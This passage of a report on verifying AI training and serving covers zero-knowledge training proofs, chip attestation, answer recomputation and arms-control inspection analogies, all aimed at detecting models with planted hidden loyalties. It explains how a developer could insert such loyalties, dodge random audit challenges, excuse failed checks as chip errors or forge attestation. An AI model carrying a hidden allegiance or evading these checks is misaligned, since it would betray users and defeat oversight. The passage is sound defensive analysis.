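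*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical for long training runs and proposed that both sides rerun parts of the training on a computing cluster they both trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposed six layers of verification that rely on chips, monitoring devices and people. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cited Baker and colleagues as reporting that proofs would increase the cost of training about 500,000-fold. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

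Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that figure applies only to systems that prove the whole calculation. Their own design, from June 2026, proves random samples of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.
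3. During training, the chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the developer publishes these in a chain of hashes. Network taps, which the auditor attaches to the cables between machines, fingerprint the traffic independently.
4. Once the auditor has signed the latest entry, so that the developer cannot rewrite the chain, the auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns it from stored weights and proves that a random sample of the results is correct and matches the fingerprints.

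Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for training that never took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a separate design for monitoring the traffic in and out of a data centre, suggests that available hardware could handle more than 100,000 AI chips. In this design, the two sides also generate random numbers jointly, through a kind of remote coin toss, so that neither can steer the choice of what to check.

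In the fourth step, the developer proves that 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each set of results are correct. If at least 1% of the numbers in a set were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 10^20. If one number in 10,000 were wrong, the sample would miss them all 63% of the time. Unlike most earlier systems, this one checks the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed. The auditor sees only a hash of the training procedure.

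### Two to ten per cent, in three years

For a 405-billion-weight model with a $100 million training budget, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of $2 million to $10 million. Most of this comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can repeat any step exactly. They based the estimate for that part on tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, so the cost at full scale is uncertain.

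This overhead also can't be compared directly with the 500,000-fold estimate, because it leaves out the computation needed to make the proofs. Proving samples from every layer of one training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures. Three hundred such proofs would take three months. They expect all the proofs together to use a fraction of a percent of the training budget, but this assumes a mix of challenges, most of which presumably cover much less than a full step. An auditor who checks one layer of a step may miss tampering in another.

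The team expects a working proof of concept within about 36 months, around mid-2029, and lists 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, for a full language model in its ordinary arithmetic. Nobody has done this yet, and the team proposes starting with a model of a million weights. It says a fundamental obstacle at this step would force it to redesign the protocol.

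The design also leaves out much of how developers now build frontier models. It does not yet cover training spread over several data centres, traffic between chips inside one machine, or mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from grades on its own answers. This is probably the most serious gap for hidden allegiances, because an insider could plant a loyalty at that stage by changing what the grader rewards, even if the developer had proved that the pre-training run was flawless.

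### A brief change near the end

Suppose an auditor challenges 300 training steps at random, and each challenge is thorough enough to expose any tampering in that step. The chance of catching a developer that tampered with a share p of the steps is 1 − (1 − p)^300:

| Share of steps with tampering | In a run of a million steps | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 steps | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 26% |
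| 0.01% | 100 steps | 3% |

A hundred steps could be enough to plant an allegiance. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to make their model loyal to a politician, and 100 steps could process that many at 600 conversations per step. The auditor would need about 30,000 challenges for a 95% chance of catching this. A developer could make detection even less likely by training the loyalty in secret and inserting the altered weights between two recorded steps. Only one link in the record would be false, and 300 challenges would have about a 0.03% chance of finding it.

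Random challenges are therefore much more likely to expose a developer that misreports a large part of its training than one that makes a brief change near the end, and later training is least likely to undo a late change. The auditor can improve the odds by challenging some parts of the run more heavily. It should always check that the released weights match the last recorded ones, and could demand proofs for every step near the end. Short phases are also easier to cover. If post-training took 5,000 steps and the developer tampered with 100 of them (2%), 300 random challenges would catch it 99.8% of the time. An attacker who expected this could move the change to an earlier phase, but later training might then weaken the loyalty.

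A failed challenge also doesn't prove tampering, because a chip error could have caused it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips would make between 100 and 1,000 undetected errors in a training run of this size, so a dishonest developer could blame a failed challenge on one of them. An auditor could respond to any failure by challenging the neighbouring steps and examining the data they used.

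### What the proofs assume

FlashProve, Song's system and Sable rely mainly on hash functions. The arguments for their security depend on the assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash, and on treating the hash function's outputs as random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use Poseidon, a newer hash function designed to reduce the computation that proofs require. Functions of that type would reduce the computation for one part of Sable several-fold, but Solberg avoids them because they would require a further assumption about security.

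zkLLM relies on elliptic curves instead, and a large quantum computer could break the assumption behind them. Its owner could then forge proofs, so a regulator who wants to rely on proofs for decades should prefer the systems based on hashes.

The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 targets lattice problems. It does not weaken these proofs, because hash functions and elliptic curves do not depend on those problems. That week US officials also urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption because of separate, still unpublished discoveries. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether those discoveries affect proof systems, though the officials' advice suggests that elliptic curves are at greater risk than hashes.

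Software bugs may be a more immediate danger. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol has all three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. But they tested the programs that carry out the protocol rather than proving them correct, so a bug there could let a false proof through.

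## Showing that the model in service is the one that was examined

A clean audit gives customers no assurance if their requests go to another model, or to the same model with different instructions. Aguirre and Millet describe the simplest case, in which an auditor correctly certifies one model, the provider puts a different one into service, and users cannot tell. Zero-knowledge proofs could expose the switch, but they still take far more computing power than generating the answers. Developers can use less computing power by having a chip sign a statement of what it is running (attestation) or by letting someone rerun a sample of the answers (recomputation).

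A developer can also change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. Anthropic's short-lived limits on Claude Fable 5 were designed to do this. When a classifier, a separate program that screened requests, detected work on frontier language models, the service would weaken Fable's help by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the activations. Forethought, in *Notes on Inference Integrity*, warns that a developer could use the same methods to make an impartial model favour a company or government. The developer could limit the change to members of one political party, or to a single person, and quickly undo it. Forethought wants developers to promise not to make such changes secretly, and to publish standards for the whole service, not just the model. Outsiders would still need a way to check that developers were keeping the promise.

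### What has to match

An audit carries over to a customer's service only if everything that can affect the answers is the same. The table starts from the settings that Song would tie to a model's published identity, and adds filters, routing and hardware:

| Part of the service | How a change could favour a principal |
|---|---|
| Weights, and the number format that stores them | An altered model answers, or coarser rounding tips close decisions |
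| System prompt and other hidden text | An instruction tells the model to prefer one supplier |
| Tools and data sources | A search tool puts the principal's pages first |
| Filters and classifiers | A filter blocks criticism of the principal |
| Routing rules | One ministry's requests go to a different model |
| Sampling rule, which picks each word from the likely ones | The server keeps drawing until the answer suits the principal |
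| Serving software | A program edits the answers on their way out |
| Type of chip | Slightly different arithmetic leads to a different answer |

CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a model on an NVIDIA chip answered a greeting politely, while a copy with identical weights on a Mac opened the Calculator program.

A developer can commit to most of these details without revealing them by hashing each part, combining the hashes into one fingerprint for the whole service, and publishing that fingerprint. Some parts, such as a system prompt that includes today's date, change for innocent reasons, so for these the fingerprint should cover the template and the rule for filling it in.

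### How attestation works

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed-off area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how such a chip shows outsiders what it is running. Adapted to a customer who wants to know which model is answering, the process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
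2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the program that serves the model. That program then hashes the weights, the system prompt and the other settings.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs the hashes together with this number, which prevents the developer from reusing an old report. It also includes an encryption key that the enclave has just created.
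4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those in the auditor's report.
5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its prompt with the enclave's key, so that no other machine can read it.

A hash is useful only if someone knows which file produced it. When software is open source, anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes, a check that Huawei's inspectors struggled to make. Outsiders can't do this for secret weights, so the customer needs an auditor to confirm that the hash belongs to the file the auditor examined. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes running the audit itself in an enclave, which ties the results to a particular model. Users could later check that they were talking to that model. The researchers have built a prototype.

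Attestation also makes it harder to single out one customer. If a ministry and a bank receive the same hashes, any special rule for the ministry has to be in the software or settings that the auditor examined.

### Three ways it can fail

The system depends on the chip manufacturer. If the secrets in the chip leak, or the manufacturer certifies a key that does not belong to a genuine chip, someone can forge the reports. Trask and colleagues point out that the machine's operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to deceive a customer. The manufacturer also keeps the lowest layers of software secret, but these are the same for every user, so they are poorly suited to attacking one customer.

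A physical attack can bypass the manufacturer's protections. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, a developer could sign a report that names the audited weights while running others. The problem is more serious here than in most uses of attestation because the developer under suspicion, or a cloud company working for it, houses the machine. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, secure hardware also needs enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

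The largest models also need more secure memory than one chip has. A model with a trillion weights would fill the memory of 25 NVIDIA H100 chips. The customer would need valid reports from all of them, and the chips would have to encrypt everything they send one another. According to the summary of the May 2026 workshop, current systems are generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale.

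### Rerunning a sample of the answers

Recomputation lets a verifier check replies from thousands of servers without having to trust those servers. The developer logs every request, including the hidden prompt, along with the reply and the random numbers used to choose its words, and regularly publishes a hash of the log. The verifier then picks entries at random, and a trusted machine reruns them with the audited weights to check whether it gets the logged replies. Customers can help by confirming that their own exchanges appear in the log unaltered.

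Rerunning 1% of the answers adds about 1% to the computing bill, far less than proving the same share with FlashProve would. But the trusted machine needs the weights. Song notes that customers of closed models have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt, so someone else has to check for them. The machine could be kept under guard at the developer's site, or it could be an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a prototype in which an enclave recalculates selected blocks of the work, and the customer can use several enclaves at once to check more of it.

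To test whether a logged reply came from the examined model, the verifier feeds the reply back into that model one token at a time and checks at each point whether the model would have chosen the next token. Generating the reply again and comparing the two is unreliable, because the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. AI chips round after each addition, so the result can vary slightly with the order of the additions, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different sub-network. Once one token of the reply differs, everything after it may differ too.

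Knowing the random numbers makes this check much stricter. Suppose the model gives "Acme" a 60% chance and "Borealis" a 40% chance, and the server draws a number between 0 and 1, choosing Acme if it is below 0.6. A verifier who knows the number was 0.3 can reject "Borealis", but without the number would have to accept either name. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) develops a check of this kind to catch thieves who hide stolen weights in ordinary replies, and also to reveal bugs and other anomalies in how a server runs a model.

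### What the tolerance leaves to a cheat

The verifier has to allow for rounding differences. If rounding can move the boundary between Acme and Borealis by 0.1 percentage points, the verifier must accept either name when the random number falls between 0.599 and 0.601. A developer that always chose Acme in those cases would raise Acme's share only from 60% to 60.1%.

A tolerance that lets some tokens fail the check is much more dangerous. If a verifier accepts any reply in which at most 1% of the tokens are wrong, a developer can replace five tokens in a 500-token report, which is enough to change the recommended supplier. A strict limit on every token is safer, but a reply from the examined model will occasionally fail it, so the developer and verifier need an agreed way to investigate failures.

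Song's measurements suggest that a strict limit on each calculation is practical. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix calculations fell outside the permitted rounding error. Song's system has a much looser default limit on wrong tokens, because it is meant to catch developers who save money by running a cheaper model.

Another solution is to make the arithmetic repeat exactly, so that the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences in the results. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Eigen Labs had done this in a commercial service for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. But this method requires compatible hardware and a fixed order of calculation, which developers of large models may not accept.

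None of these checks helps if the developer can choose the random numbers freely. In the example, a developer that tried five sets of numbers would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer that recommended Borealis, and could log only that one. To prevent this, the developer can commit to a secret number before it sees the request, and the customer can then supply another. The server has to derive its random choices from both.

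### What works today and what companies have only announced

Participants in the May workshop thought that current methods were enough to prove which version of a model is running, and that such proof would be commercially useful. By then Anthropic had publicly pledged to build a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing outputs so that people can trace them to particular weights.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built the prototype and was running it on production traffic. It also said that it signs all its internal token traffic, and that this had caught one rare, harmless error. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it expects to use several methods. Anthropic has not said that customers can check the signatures on the answers they receive. The system can therefore help the company catch an intruder or a rogue employee, but it doesn't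 protect customers against the company's leaders.

Confidential audits have advanced further. The 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. In the summer of 2026, auditors used OpenMined's software to test a commercial model while keeping both the model and their unpublished tests confidential. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts never before used with any model, covering dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private tests on the same model.

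Both sides had to approve the code before the enclave would run it. The design lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing measurements by NVIDIA. They found that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which an evaluator would have had to trust Google at several points. Google could not remove all its proprietary code from the model's software, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the data centre, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The paper's claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore a little too strong.

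The audits did not look for hidden allegiances, though the same arrangement would also work for a matched test with a secret list of names. The audits also gave ordinary Gemini users no way to check that they were using the model AVERI tested. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score.

Some companies already sell attested services, mostly to protect customers' data. Tinfoil (2026) says its Modelwrap system guarantees that customers are getting a specific set of open weights. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that the Canadian developer Cohere had added confidential computing to a product for businesses, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read customers' prompts. Cohere plans to release the serving software so that auditors can inspect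 it.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes public logs that keep old certificates and code changes, so auditors can later check what ran on a given day. As a reason for caution, Miller reports that the routing service OpenRouter cut off three providers, apparently including one that sells only attested services, after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them.

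Other projects are at an earlier stage. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research by the US government's AI testing centre and OpenMined but reports no results.

### Which updates should void an audit

Attestation can tell a customer that something has changed, but someone has to decide whether the change matters. Reasonable rules for hidden allegiances would be:

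| Change | What happens to the audit |
|---|---|
| Any further training | It lapses until auditors have tested the new version and examined the added data |
| System prompt, tools, filters or routing | It lapses until auditors have read the change and repeated the tests it could affect |
| Number format or type of chip | It lapses until the old tests give nearly the same results on the new system |
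| Serving software | It stands if a reviewer confirms that the change cannot affect the answers |
| No change | It expires after a fixed period, because auditors' methods improve |

A customer's software can enforce these rules by refusing to send prompts to any version whose hashes an auditor has not approved. Urgent security fixes can't always wait for a full audit, so a ministry could, for instance, use an unaudited version for translations and keep the previous one for procurement until the auditors have finished.

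Audits at fixed intervals are a poor substitute for examining each version of a model. MINT Research reports that from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to commission yearly outside audits of their compliance with the state's AI law. Anthropic released at least three versions of Claude Fable in 2026, so a yearly examination could miss most of them.

Auditors can save work by giving a new version the same tasks as the last one and looking at where the answers differ. Suppose the new version changes its decision about a suspected principal's company in 400 purchasing tasks. If the changes were random, the company should gain about as many contracts as it loses. If it gains 240 and loses 160, the probability of so large a gain by chance is less than one in 10,000. The auditors would still have to rule out innocent causes, such as newer training data that shows the company's products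 have improved. The comparison would miss an allegiance that both versions share, or one that activates only after a password.

According to MINT Research, Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, proposed in July 2026 that outsiders also examine versions saved during training. Apollo is mainly concerned about models that scheme for their own ends, but its proposal would help with hidden allegiances too. If favouritism first appeared between two saved versions, the auditors could start by checking the data and grading rules the developer used between those versions.

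### What hosting by the customer solves

A customer that runs the model on its own machines can prevent many of these changes. The developer cannot swap the weights, reroute a request or add a hidden instruction from outside unless the software has a remote connection that allows it. The customer can also log everything, test the model without the developer watching, and decide when to install a new version.

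Most developers will not hand over closed weights without protection. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, is meant to protect them by releasing the key to the encrypted weights only to approved software in an enclave. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the key can be refused if the software changes, and that approvals have to be kept up to date. But Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

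Under this arrangement the customer has the machine, so the developer now bears the risk of a physical attack. The customer could break into the enclave and copy the weights. An American developer would probably accept that risk with an American hospital, but not with a Chinese ministry.

Hosting also does not protect the customer against an allegiance that was already in the weights when they arrived, and the enclave that protects the developer's secrets stops the customer from examining the weights. The customer can refuse updates for a while, but it cannot use the same model forever, as the D.C. Circuit majority observed of the Department of War. Each new version needs its own audit before the customer installs it.

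## What arms control offers: inspection of secret objects and confidence-building

A Chinese ministry has little reason to accept an American auditor's report or an American chip maker's signature, so it would want to inspect an American model itself. The American government would not want the ministry to learn how the model works. Rival states have faced the same conflict over weapons for decades. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that these states seldom agree to limit their weapons because an inspection thorough enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement may also reveal enough to endanger that state.

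### Why states refuse inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that secretly builds a weapon succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and everyone then finds out. If it does not succeed, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ, so the total chance that the rival finds out is λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, inspections that raise τ from 0.2 to 0.9 raise this chance from 28% to 91%. An agreement can last only if this chance, multiplied by what a cheat would lose, outweighs what the cheat hopes to gain. But inspectors may also learn where the state is weak, and if they learn too much, their government does better by breaking the agreement and exploiting those weaknesses.

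Deterring a hidden allegiance depends even more on inspection than deterring a new weapon does. In the model, a new weapon becomes visible as soon as it exists, but a planted allegiance can stay secret after it succeeds. The chance of discovery is then only τ, which is 20% in the example without inspections.

Iraq is the most damaging case of a state refusing inspections for reasons other than guilt. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government repeatedly obstructed weapons inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was mainly protecting himself. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also guarded his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. An AI developer has less at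 stake but faces a similar problem, because sharing the training records that might reveal an allegiance would also expose its most valuable methods.

### How treaties limited what inspectors saw

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) avoided the problem by limiting the inspections. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them in its own factories. The final treaty let each side permanently watch one of the other's factories. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

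The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. American engineers devised a sensor for the factory gate to show whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Inspectors also told the two missiles apart by the neutrons each gave off, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The United States knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

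The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows "managed access", under which an inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of searching them all. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but as of 2025 no member had done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not used this right when a great power backed the suspected state.

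Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The inspectors chose a missile after they arrived and counted its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their shape. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

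### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Counting the objects under the covers does not show that they are real warheads, so a state that promises to dismantle some could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors can measure the radiation from an object, but detailed measurements would reveal how the host builds its warheads.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on how to inspect secret objects, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They planned to check a few agreed attributes of each object, such as whether it contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether there was more than a certain amount of it. The equipment would make the measurements behind an information barrier, which processes the secret data automatically and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The three parties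 never put the system into regular use.

Each side has reason to distrust such a device. The host worries that it secretly records the measurements, and the inspector worries that it shows a green light whatever it measures. From 2007, Britain and Norway jointly developed a simple information barrier on the principle that both sides should know the whole design and choose at random which copy to use.

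Suppose there are ten identical copies of the measuring device. The inspector picks one at random to use on the warhead and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 90% chance that it ends up with the inspector's engineers. If the host has rigged two or more, at least one always does. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead, because it may still contain secret data. The method works only if the engineers can recognise a rigged copy, so the device has to be simple.

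Another weakness of checking attributes is that any lump of the right plutonium will pass. The alternative is to compare each object with a reference warhead, or template. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes this as harder to do but more robust against important kinds of cheating.

### A measurement with a known result

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe a way to make the comparison without measuring anything secret. They apply the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through each warhead towards a set of detectors, which are tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. The process has five steps:

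1. The two sides agree on a total, say 5,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would show if nothing stood in the beam.
2. The host privately works out what a genuine warhead would add to each detector. If it would add 2,000 bubbles at one position, the host preloads the detector for that position with 3,000 and covers it so that nobody can see them.
3. The host offers the detectors in matching pairs. The inspector decides which of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.
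4. They expose both objects to the same beam.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows about 5,000.

The counts vary randomly, typically by about 71, the square root of the total. The inspector learns nothing from this variation either, because the host's preload varies in the same random way. Whether the host preloaded 3,000 bubbles or 1,000, the preload and the bubbles added during the measurement together behave exactly like a single random count averaging 5,000, which is what the inspector could have predicted before the inspection.

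A fake that let more neutrons through might add 2,300 bubbles instead of 2,000. The detector would then show 5,300, exceeding the agreed total of 5,000 by more than four times the usual variation. The host could try to hide this by preloading one detector of the pair with only 2,700 bubbles. But if the inspector put that detector behind the reference warhead, the two counts would be 4,700 and 5,300. The host would have a one in two chance of escaping detection once, and about a 3% chance of escaping it five times. In Glaser and Goldston's simulations, the method could reveal the removal of 543 grams of tungsten from a test object, 7% of the tungsten it contained.

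*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, with a total of about 1,200 bubbles. A matching pattern gave the expected flat result. Three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that a matching pattern would produce by chance about 1% of the time, so inspectors would have wanted to repeat the test.

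In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, raise two serious objections. First, the method shows only that the objects are alike. Without a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, they could all be identical empty containers. Second, a failed test can reveal the secret. If the neutron beam never switched on, for example, the detectors would show the preloads, from which the inspector could work out the design.

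Glaser and Goldston propose a way to handle failed tests. Someone photographs the detectors without looking at them, and nobody develops the film until the host has privately checked that the detectors show nothing secret. The inspector then compares the detectors with the photographs. Like the hash of a file, the film stops the host from changing the result while checking it.

### Where the analogy fails

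Plutonium gives off radiation that anyone with the right instrument can measure, but nobody has found a comparable signal for a model's loyalty. Help Net Security makes the same point about military AI, where a model's weights give no outward sign of whether it would escalate a conflict. An auditor could put a probe or a set of prompts behind an information barrier, but a green light would mean only that the model had passed that test. If the test misses most planted loyalties, a perfect information barrier would not improve it, and would hide the raw results that might have made a careful auditor suspicious.

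Comparing two models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because their hashes either match or don't, with no random variation, and repeating the check takes almost no effort. But the Sandia researchers' objection about the reference applies in full. No model is known to be free of hidden allegiances, so models that match may all have the same one.

Glaser and colleagues would take the reference warhead from a missile base, because a state is unlikely to rely on a fake for its own defence. A Chinese ministry could likewise ask for the model that American government agencies use. If the hash of its copy matched the hash of theirs, indiscriminate sabotage would be unlikely, since it would hurt the agencies too. The model could still have an allegiance to the American government, because it could behave normally for the agencies and act only against foreign users.

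Software is also easy to copy and swap. Inspectors at Votkinsk could watch a gate because missiles had to be moved by truck, but a model with a trillion weights fits on a small portable drive. Arms control also tolerates minor cheating. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) quotes the American official Paul Nitze's standard of detecting any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles might not be militarily significant, but one disloyal copy of a model in a defence ministry might be.

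### What carries over

Arms control's practices for guarding objects and equipment are more useful for AI than its measurements. The developer and outside inspectors could seal the machine that holds the examined weights and keep it under joint guard, with cameras, from the audit until the machine is retired. This would make it hard to replace the weights or attack the chip. Such tampering is the main weakness of attestation when the developer has the machine.

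The Anglo-Norwegian approach to equipment suits small devices, such as one that only computes hashes. The two sides could design such a device together, build many copies and dismantle most of them. An advanced AI chip is far too complicated for this, since an engineer who took one apart could easily miss a hidden function.

Random choice also works well for checking servers, if the developer must first commit to a list of them. If it runs 1,000 servers and has put an altered model on 20, an inspector who checks 100 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of those 20. If only the server that handles the ministry's requests is altered, the chance is 10%, so the ministry should insist on checking the servers it uses.

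Managed access could cover training records. A developer might hide its training methods but show inspectors every post-training example that mentions a person, company or government on an agreed list. Inspectors could also check a random sample of the other examples for any that should have been included. This would help against crude poisoning but not against the innocent-looking data in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments.

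Mittelsteadt proposes a similar division for weapons such as drones. Inspectors would examine only "verification zones", such as the software that fires the weapon, and treat everything else as a black box that AI might control. A ministry could likewise let a foreign model summarise bids but use ordinary software, which inspectors can read, to calculate the scores from the original documents. This would limit what a disloyal model could influence, though it would not show that the model is loyal.

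### Proposals for inspections between states

Nuclear inspectors begin with what a state declares. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they measure the declared material and keep the declared sites under surveillance. They must also check that the state has no secret sites. Baker and colleagues apply this pattern to AI. States would declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for, and verifiers would check that the declarations are true and complete.

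The six proposed layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each could in principle reveal a violation even if the others failed. Both sides would vet the taps and sensors and take a random sample of them apart. They could rerun declared work on a small "trusted cluster", where the verifier supplies and guards the computers and the developer's side controls everything that leaves the building. Verifiers would also track random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, to prevent anyone from assembling a secret cluster.

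Baker and colleagues designed these layers to oversee work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They say that checking whether 90% of a frontier model's training data follows a rule would be within scope, but checking all of it might not be. This leaves a large gap for hidden allegiances, because the training that made Lamerton and Roger's models loyal could easily fall within a power meter's margin of error.

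The layers that rely on people could cover some of this gap, depending on how many people the plot needs. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each accomplice independently had a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of it being exposed would be 92% with 50 accomplices and 14% with three. An engineer with access to the post-training data might need no accomplices.

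Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, look at how one state could test another's model. They see three main difficulties: confirming that the right model is being tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and having a test that works. Secure chips could help with the first two, although existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. They warn that even if engineers solve those problems, many important properties may remain impossible to verify because the science of testing models is still immature. Hidden loyalty is probably one of these properties.

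Estimates of how soon such inspections could start differ somewhat. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods need years of research, but physical access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, is more optimistic about data centres. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on their use within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by building a shared centre for running checks on private data.

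Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid new chips altogether. It assumes that the United States and China will never trust the same advanced chip. Taps on the cables in a data centre would capture everything the AI servers send and receive, but the verifier would get only hashes of this data. The verifier would later pick some hashes at random, and the developer would bring the matching data into a sealed room. There, separate computers made by different parties would rerun the work and compare results. Only an answer in an agreed format would leave the room. Cankaya wants the system to add less than 10% to hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

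Rerunning the work would reveal whether another model had been secretly substituted for the declared one, but not whether the declared model has a hidden allegiance. Cankaya also proposes letting the verifier's software examine the prompts and answers in the sealed room. That software would need a way to recognise favouritism and would face the same difficulties as any other auditor.

States would also have to agree on what to do when a check fails. A mismatch might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the verifier's software. If the developer can blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks deter nobody, but if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing steps that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

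The leading state may not want such an agreement. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that AI companies send narrowly defined, tamper-evident records to a secretariat that the United States and China would run jointly. It concedes that a state with a decisive lead in AI would have little reason to take part, since monitoring would warn its rivals. Such a state's refusal would therefore be only weak evidence that its models are disloyal.

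### Who would do the inspecting

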